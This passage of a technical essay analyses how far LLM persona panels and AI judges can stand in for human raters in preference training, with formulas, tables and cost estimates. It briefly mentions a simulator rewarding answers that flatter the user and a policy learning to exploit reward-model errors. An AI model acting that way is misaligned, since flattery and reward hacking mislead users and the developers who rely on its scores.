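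Neither condition requires the personas to agree with people. Kang states that the claim is "not about agreement of scores" and expects the two panels' scores to differ, as they would between New York and Jakarta. A panel that scored each response by its word count would meet both conditions, and it would need only one member, since every member would give a response the same score. Kang wants to compare optimisation methods, and a different population may be adequate for that. A developer who wants an assistant that New Yorkers like can't rely on a panel from Jakarta without knowing how tastes differ between the two cities.

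The formula for L can make a poor panel look efficient, because it requires fewer personas when their answers are too alike. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for instance, gave less varied answers than people did. If a panel's ratings have half the standard deviation they should have and the gap stays the same, the required number of personas falls by three-quarters.

### How many people a simulator is worth

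*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) measures how much simulated answers reveal about a human population. Its measure, the effective human sample size, is the number of real respondents whose answers would be as informative as the simulator's. Estimating it requires calibration questions that many people have already answered.

For each of these questions, they generate k simulated answers with average m and standard deviation s, and draw an interval around the average. In the simplest version it is

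m ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k),

where C is a number above 1 that widens the interval to allow for the model's bias. With few answers the interval is wide and usually contains the human average. As k grows, the interval closes in on the model's own average. In their illustration, 40% of people would answer yes but 60% of simulated respondents do. By about 18 simulated answers, the interval no longer contains the true 40%.

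Huang and colleagues increase k, the number of simulated evaluations, as long as the intervals miss the human sample's average on no more than 2.5% of the calibration questions. They use 2.5% rather than 5% for a 95% interval because the sample's average is only an estimate of the true average. When an interval misses the true average, the sample's average has about a 50% chance of being even further from the interval, so the observed misses could be as few as half of the real ones.

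The chosen k is then used to compute an interval for a new question. If the human averages are about as likely to be too high as too low, the interval contains the true human average with a probability of at least 95% minus √(2/number of calibration questions). With 231 questions, this minimum is about 86%, and in the experiments coverage was close to the target or better. The guarantee holds on average over new questions from the same pool as the calibration questions. For assistant training, the pool would be responses that many people have rated. As the policy changes, its new responses stop resembling that pool, and the guarantee no longer holds.

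Dividing the chosen k by C gives the effective human sample size. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Suppose a language model contained 50 people from the population and passed each question to one of them at random. A million queries would reveal the average opinion of those 50 people exactly, but nothing about anybody else, so the effective sample size would be 50.

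One study tested eight language models on two collections of questions. In OpinionQA, the models played American adults with a profile of their age, income, religion and politics. GPT-4o ranked highest, with answers worth those of about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer GPT-5 mini ranked below all three. On multiple-choice maths questions for 11- to 14-year-olds, every model's answers were worth those of about 20 pupils or fewer. The pupils' profiles contained only gender, age and eligibility for free school meals, which reveal little about the mistakes a child will make.

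**The figure of 58 depends on how the interval is calculated.** For these tests, Huang and colleagues used a more cautious formula than the one above. With GPT-4o, it gives an interval that extends at least 0.36 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1, and it would give 58 real respondents an equally wide one. An ordinary poll of 58 people would be more precise, because the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.15 in each direction if their answers have a standard deviation of 0.6. With that narrower formula, GPT-4o's intervals would start to miss at a smaller k, so its estimated worth would be lower than 58.

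All eight models are now old, but audits of newer models give little reason to expect a large change. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents and combined several statistical checks into one score. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers (0.82), while the same people's real answers scored 0.89. The audit does not support replacing a human sample with language models, but it finds them adequate for predicting the direction of an effect in a pilot study.

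*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares simulated and real respondents as whole individuals instead of question by question. On two surveys, no model's simulated respondents matched real respondents as well as other real respondents did, however many were simulated. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger persona panel will represent distinct kinds of user.

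### Why more personas cannot remove bias

Let b be the panel's bias, the difference between the average rating of an unlimited panel and the average rating of the whole human population. If single persona ratings have a variance of τ², the expected squared error of a panel of L personas is

b² + τ²/L.

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) derives a similar floor for the model's own error. Under the paper's assumptions, squared bias remains even with unlimited training data. Yang also claims that a well-calibrated model is as accurate as any predictor can be, but by the paper's own formula this is true only when the bias is zero. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

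A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of human ratings. The panel is as accurate as the sample when the two errors are equal, so it is worth

n = s² / (b² + τ²/L)

people. Even an unlimited panel is worth no more than s²/b². With s = 1 and b = 0.1, the ceiling is 100 people. The table assumes that personas' ratings vary as much as people's, and gives b in standard deviations.

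| Personas in the panel | Worth in people, b = 0.03 | Worth in people, b = 0.1 | Worth in people, b = 0.352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 92 | 50 | 7 |
| 500 | 345 | 83 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 526 | 91 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 1,111 | 100 | 8 |

The last column uses the average difference that Peng and colleagues found between digital twins and people. With a bias of that size, going from 100 personas to 1,000 adds less than one person's worth of information. Huang and colleagues use a different method but get the same pattern, because their effective sample size is also inversely proportional to the squared gap between the averages divided by the variance.

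For preference training, b should be the bias in the difference between two responses' ratings, because a bias that raises both ratings equally cancels out. Similarly, s should be the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. The bias of 0.352 comes from single averages, so the bias in a comparison could be smaller, or larger if the model's ratings are skewed towards one response.

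When the bias reverses the order of two responses, a larger panel is more likely to pick the wrong one. The earlier panel turned people's half-point preference for the plain reply into a half-point preference for the upbeat one. If the difference between a persona's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2, a single persona picks the plain reply 40% of the time, a panel of 16 picks it 16% of the time, and a panel of 100 picks it less than 1% of the time. A developer who checks only whether the result is stable would find the largest panel the most convincing.

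Conversely, a biased panel can still pick the right winner if its bias is smaller than the real gap between the replies. If people prefer one reply by 0.3 standard deviations and the panel's bias is 0.1, a large enough panel will pick that reply. The ceiling of s²/b² applies to how precisely a panel measures the size of a preference, which matters when training uses the scores themselves as rewards.

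Human answers can correct the bias in simulated answers, but the simulated answers may then add little information. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, using the human decisions to correct the simulated ones. The combined data were no more informative than 11,275 human decisions. In two large surveys with 100 human responses, the same kind of correction raised the effective sample size by up to 14%.

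### Adding different models

If the bias comes from one language model, a developer might run the personas on several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much using several models helps, using nine generic LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

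The judges often made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on less than one. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges contains about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2. An unlimited number would be worth 1/φ, or about 2.6. Here the shared errors have the same effect as b in the previous formula, since they don't shrink as the panel grows.

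The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Some shared error is normal, because people also get difficult items wrong. By the same measure, human annotators counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that compare pairs of responses. Ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed, and running them again with a different random seed added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge. A significance test found a clear preference in 79% of samples of 100 pairs when it counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. If 500 personas each judge 100 pairs, the developer therefore has 100 observations for a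 significance test, not 50,000.

Neither study used personas. Giving the judges different profiles might make their errors less similar, but the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study often gave answers close to the model's own.

### Where to stop

A panel needs L = 9τ²/b² personas to reach 90% of the ceiling. If personas vary as much as people, that is 900 personas for a bias of 0.1 and 73 for a bias of 0.352. Ratings beyond that make the winner more stable but add little information about people.

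An oversized persona panel can cost more than asking people. A persona with a stored record on GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $0.044 per comparison, compared with $0.67 for a person. A panel of 469 personas, the average size in Kang's table, would cost about $21. If their bias were 0.352, they would provide as much information as eight people, who would cost a little over $5. A panel of 73 would provide nearly as much for $3.20. On the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, all 469 would cost about 42 cents, but they would provide as much information only if Luna's bias were no larger.

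A developer can estimate κ and τ from simulated ratings alone. To estimate b, however, people have to rate some of the same responses.

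## How many interactions people must check before simulation can replace them

The number of human judgements needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. Measuring a panel's bias on a single pair of responses to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 385 people, each rating both responses. Most developers need a broader claim, either that the simulator agrees with people at a certain rate or that a policy trained on simulated feedback is about as good as one trained on human feedback.

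### Two claims and their sample sizes

To support a claim about agreement, people judge a random sample of the interactions that the simulator has already judged. If the two agree on a share p of n validated interactions, the 95% margin of error is

h = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), so n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h².

Estimating agreement of about 70% to within 5 percentage points takes 323 interactions (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025), and to within 2 points takes 2,017. A margin of 5 points is often too wide to be useful. On PRISM, for example, the best personalised reward model was less than 5 points ahead of a generic one, so checking 323 interactions could not reliably show whether personalisation had helped.

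The claim about policies needs a different test, in which people compare the two policies' outputs. The developer first chooses m, the largest acceptable shortfall below a 50% win rate. If m is 5 points, the simulation-trained policy must have a true win rate above 45%, so people could still prefer the human-trained policy by almost 55 to 45.

The developer can make the claim if the observed win rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above 45%, which limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. If the policies are in fact equally good, the result will meet this standard 80% of the time when

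n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / m².

This gives 619 comparisons for a shortfall of 5 points and 3,865 for 2 points. To pass with 619 comparisons, the simulation-trained policy must win at least 48.3% of them. With 500, it would pass only 72% of the time even if it were as good as the other policy.

| Claim | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, if it is about 70% | 323 | 2,017 |
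| Agreement, if it is about 90% | 139 | 865 |
| Policy not worse by more than the margin, true win rate 51% | 430 | 1,717 |
| Same, true win rate 50% | 619 | 3,865 |
| Same, true win rate 49% | 966 | 15,451 |

Testing a policy that is very slightly worse than its rival takes many more comparisons, especially with the narrow margin, because the policy's true win rate is closer to the limit.

The comparison also requires training a policy on human feedback, which the developer hoped to avoid. At the prices Dubois and colleagues paid, 619 comparisons cost about $186, but the 10,000 human labels used to train that policy cost $3,000. This expense makes sense only if the developer expects the result to hold for later training runs.

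### Repeated raters, groups and checkpoints

The formulas assume that every judgement is independent. In practice, one rater usually judges many interactions, and a rater who likes short answers affects all of those judgements in the same way. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar one rater's judgements are compared with those of different raters. If each rater judges k interactions, the sample has to grow by a factor of

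1 + (k − 1) × ICC.

With 20 interactions per rater and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the number of checks rises from 323 to 630 and the number of comparisons from 619 to about 1,210. The same formula applies when several raters judge the same interaction, with the correlation between their judgements as the ICC.

However many interactions R raters judge, their judgements are equivalent to at most R / ICC independent ones. With an ICC of 0.05, five experts can provide the equivalent of at most 100 independent judgements, and reaching 323 takes at least 17 raters. Assuming the same ICC, the 239 customer-service chats that Chopra and colleagues collected from 36 people are equivalent to about 186 independent ones.

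A claim about each group of users needs a full sample from each group, so five groups need 3,150 checks instead of 630. Sampling users at random is an inefficient way to collect these checks, because a group that makes up 10% of users supplies only one check in ten.

People must make even more comparisons if the policy has to pass the 5-point test in every group. With 619 comparisons per group, an equally good policy has an 80% chance of passing in each group, but only a 33% chance of passing in all five. Raising the chance of passing in all five to 80% takes about 1,126 comparisons per group, or 5,630 in total, before any correction for repeated raters.

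Developers also need to repeat these checks as training changes the policy's outputs. A developer who checks five groups at four points in training needs 4 × 3,150 = 12,600 human judgements. If the training set has 10,000 labels, having people label the whole set would take fewer judgements. This illustrates the earlier result that the break-even point can't fall below the number of checks.

Detecting only a large drop in agreement requires fewer checks. A developer needs about 279 independent checks at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% probability of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% with a one-sided 5% test.

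### Testing whether a model can take a rater's place

Developers need a standard for deciding whether a model's agreement rate is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with the human raters it would replace. The test needs at least three people to judge the same items, and it usually needs 50 to 100 items.

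It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and that rater match the others. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe each choose between the answers in 100 pairs. With Anna left out, the model matches Ben and Chloe better than she does on 13 pairs, worse on 17 and equally well on 70. Ties count for both sides, so the model does at least as well as Anna on 83% of pairs, and she does at least as well as the model on 87%.

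The model may fall short of a person by a margin ε, because it costs less. It beats Anna if a statistical test shows that its 83% is greater than her 87% minus ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. In this example, the model beats Anna with a margin of 0.2 but not with 0.1.

The developer repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe and corrects for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three, the result supports using it in their place.

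The test needs relatively few items because its margins are wide. Suppose the model is exactly as good as Anna and the two differ on 30% of items. Before the correction for several tests, the developer needs about 47 items for an 80% chance of passing against her with a margin of 0.2, 186 with 0.1, and 742 with 0.05. The recommended margins also make it easier for a model to replace an expert than a crowdworker. Calderon and colleagues justify this on the grounds that experts are expensive and their labels are more reliable, but a developer who can't tolerate mistakes may want a smaller margin.

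They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with AI assistants. Of the ten datasets, this is the closest to preference feedback. GPT-4o chose the majority answer on 68% of items there, while the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. However, each expert had judged only 82 items on average, and a typical item had just two expert judgements, so the failure doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts.

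A model can also pass the test by mostly giving the most common score. In a dataset of summaries, 89% of experts' ratings for factual consistency were 5, the top score. Mistral, a small model, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time. Across all four aspects of the summaries, Mistral's ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect and domain separately and suggest a correction for lopsided ratings.

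The test is also limited for personas because it rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge for a choice between categories always picks the majority answer. Such a judge would pass easily despite being wrong about everyone in the minority, while a perfect copy of Anna would only tie with her. The test can support replacing a rater in a pool that supplies one label per item, but it can't show that a persona represents a particular person.

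### Raters who label only a few items

Preference data often comes from many people who each judge only a few pairs, so no three of them have judged the same set. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if this doesn't reduce agreement too much.

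They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By default, they allow disagreement to rise by up to 10% after the substitution. On MultiPref, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, human agreement is 0.28. Disagreement is therefore 0.72 and may rise to about 0.79, so agreement may fall to about 0.21. The model passes if agreement stays above this limit in at least 95% of the random samples.

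In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of less accurate ones. On real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass. With three labels per item, 110 items require roughly 330 human judgements, close to the number needed to estimate agreement to within 5 points.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods raised this to 95, though some of the increase may be luck, because they chose the method using the same items they scored it on. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

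One dataset of images had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test gave the right result. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Preference data is harder to test because people agree so little. In most datasets where people compared generated images, videos or speech, human agreement was below 0.2. When agreement is this low, a model may pass only because the human labels are inconsistent, and below 0.1 even a model that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

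A model can also pass for all raters combined but fail for one group. On DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of conversations by raters from 13 demographic groups, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled the raters. When they tested each group separately, three of the four failed for Latinx raters. Testing a group separately requires at least three raters from that group for every item. A stricter version of the test also rejects models that raise agreement too much, which would be useful for detecting panels that hide differences between people.

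### Correcting simulated ratings with a human sample

Developers can still use a biased simulator by applying prediction-powered inference, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one to remove the simulator's bias from the estimate.

Suppose people compare two policies on 500 prompts and prefer the new policy on 48% of them. On the same prompts, the simulator prefers it 55% of the time. On another 50,000 prompts, the simulator prefers it 57% of the time. The extra data suggest that the first 500 prompts were slightly unfavourable to the new policy, so the human result should rise a little. If λ determines how much weight the simulator gets, the corrected estimate is

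human average + λ × (simulator's average on the large sample − simulator's average on the human sample).

With λ = 0.4, this gives 48% + 0.4 × (57% − 55%) = 48.8%. The simulator was seven points too favourable on the shared prompts, but a constant bias cancels out because the estimate uses only the difference between the simulator's two averages.

The saving depends on how well simulated ratings track human ones. Let Y be a human rating and X the simulated rating of the same interaction. With n human ratings and unlimited simulated ones, the simulator's average on the large sample is known exactly. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

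Var(Y − λX) / n = (Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(X, Y) + λ² × Var(X)) / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Substituting that value gives

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. Human ratings alone have a variance of Var(Y) / n, so the corrected estimate is equally precise with a sample that is smaller by a fraction ρ².

| Correlation with human ratings | Reduction in human sample | Human comparisons instead of 619 |
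|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 595 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 520 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 397 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 223 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 118 |

Naous and colleagues trained simulators that correlated with users' ratings at about 0.4, so they would save roughly one human judgement in six. The saving depends on the correlation for single interactions, so using the 0.77 that Dou and colleagues report for group averages would greatly overstate it.

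With n human ratings and N simulated ones, the saving is ρ² / (1 + n/N). Ten simulated ratings per human rating give 91% of the saving possible with an unlimited number. In the test mentioned earlier, 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and 100,000 simulated ones were together as informative as 11,275 human decisions, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

The choice of λ matters when the correlation ρ is low. If λ is 1 and the human and simulated ratings vary equally, the method helps only when ρ is above 0.5. At 0.4, it needs 20% more people than using no simulator. The best λ avoids this, but developers have to estimate it from the human sample, so the benefit is less certain when that sample is small.

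The interactions that people rate must also be a random sample. If people rate only the cases where the simulator is unsure, the estimate will be biased without a further correction.

### When the judge is weaker than the policy

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on these savings for tasks scored right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the required number of human labels by more than half, even with unlimited scores from the judge.

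The judge's own mistakes can greatly limit how much it reduces the human sample. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 90% of exam questions correctly, make their mistakes independently, and never give the same wrong answer. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. Out of 100 answers, it marks 81 correct and 19 wrong, but nine of those 19 are right answers to questions that the judge got wrong. The judge's marks agree with the true marks 91% of the time, but the correlation between them is only 0.69, and using the judge's marks reduces the human sample by 47%.

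If the judge were 98% accurate and the model only 70%, the same calculation would give a 94% saving. Judges are therefore most useful for evaluating models much weaker than themselves. In experiments on exam questions and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

High agreement may not reduce the number of interactions people must check. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with the true score 90% of the time but provides no information. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can also be biased by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 95% agreement, one policy's score could be 5 points too high and another's 5 points too low, so the ranking is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points.

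A judge that is weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks each of those additional correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

The theorem applies less directly to personas, because there is no correct answer to whether a reply should be long or short. Accuracy at the task doesn't measure how well a persona represents someone's taste. The correlation between persona and human ratings still determines how much smaller the sample can be, and halving it requires a correlation of at least 0.71.

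### Using a panel's prediction in a test with people

A panel of simulated personas may predict which of two versions people will prefer even when no persona matches a particular user. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) uses this prediction to make a human experiment more sensitive.

An ordinary two-sided test splits its 5% risk of a false positive equally between the two directions. Benomar and colleagues assign more of that risk to the direction the panel predicts, so an effect in that direction needs less evidence to count as significant, and an effect in the other direction needs more. The total risk stays at 5% even if the panel is wrong, as long as the developer records the prediction before seeing the human results.

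Suppose an experiment is large enough for the ordinary test to detect a real difference 80% of the time. The table shows how often the experiment would detect the same difference after shifting the risk.

| Division of the 5% risk | Panel predicts correctly | Panel predicts wrongly | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 2.5% | 80% | 80% | – |
| 3.75% and 1.25% | 85% | 71% | 65% |
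| 4.5% and 0.5% | 87% | 59% | 76% |

The panel was 75–80% accurate in the earlier A/B simulation. If it were as accurate in new tests, the moderate shift would be justified, but the larger one would bring little or no benefit.

When personas do correspond to real users, their individual ratings contain more information. Benomar and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to cases where the relationship between simulated and human ratings isn't linear. For instance, a simulator might give poor and average answers almost the same score but separate average and excellent ones clearly. Their method uses the rating and transformations of it, such as its square, and selects the version that gives the most precise estimate. Too many transformations make the estimate less stable when the human sample is small.

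They tested both methods with three Mistral models on people's ratings of films, jokes, music and books, and report substantial savings in experimental costs. The personas came from each user's past ratings, which developers may not have for users of a new assistant.

### Sending people the pairs that matter most

For training, people may need to correct only the labels that a model is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find these labels.

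A language model first labels every preference pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then measure how much higher the reward model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. A large gap suggests that the label fits the general pattern, while a small or negative gap suggests that it is hard to predict or wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends people the next most doubtful ones. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the language model's most reliable labels, and repeat the process.

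Xu and colleagues report that their labels for Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries were about as accurate as full human labelling, with only 6–7% of the human effort. Policies trained on these labels also outperformed policies trained on the full human datasets. A language model apparently judged that comparison, so people might not prefer the same policies.

The saving is much larger than the 16% from prediction-powered inference because the two methods have different purposes. Xu and colleagues choose pairs where the model is probably wrong, which improves the training data but would give a misleading estimate of overall accuracy. A developer with 10,000 pairs might send 600–700 to people for correction, then have people check another 323 at random to estimate agreement.

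This approach could also miss a consistent bias. In the earlier example, a simulator chose answers that praised the user's question in 180 of 200 relevant pairs. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to score praise highly, so the 80 wrong labels would look reliable. The 20 labels where the simulator correctly chose the answer without praise would look suspicious, and the method might even reverse them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the apparently reliable labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, which is fewer than ten pairs in 10,000.

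In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each choice instead of correcting a model's labels. Ordinary offline training collects all its preference pairs from the starting policy. Their system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so later pairs come from an improved policy. It also uses the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to select pairs whose labels are likely to be informative. Adding a small constant to the training signal prevents the sudden loss of performance they saw in earlier online methods.

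In experiments with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, this approach needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues predict by extrapolation that one million choices would match offline training on a billion.

These experiments simulated all human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model chose between the answers in training and also calculated the final win rates on 1,000 new prompts. Its choices varied at random but followed one set of preferences. Real raters differ from each other, which could make it harder to tell which pairs are informative. A policy could also learn to exploit errors in the reward model, and the final evaluation would count this as an improvement.

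If the tenfold saving holds with real people, 20,000 human choices would do the job of 200,000, reducing the cost from $60,000 to $6,000 at $0.30 per label. Simulating the same 20,000 choices on Astra would cost $360, but the set-up ($5,000) and 1,000 checks ($300) assumed earlier would bring the total to $5,660. Human feedback would therefore cost $340 more, and people would have to be available throughout training because the system needs their answers before it can choose the next pairs.
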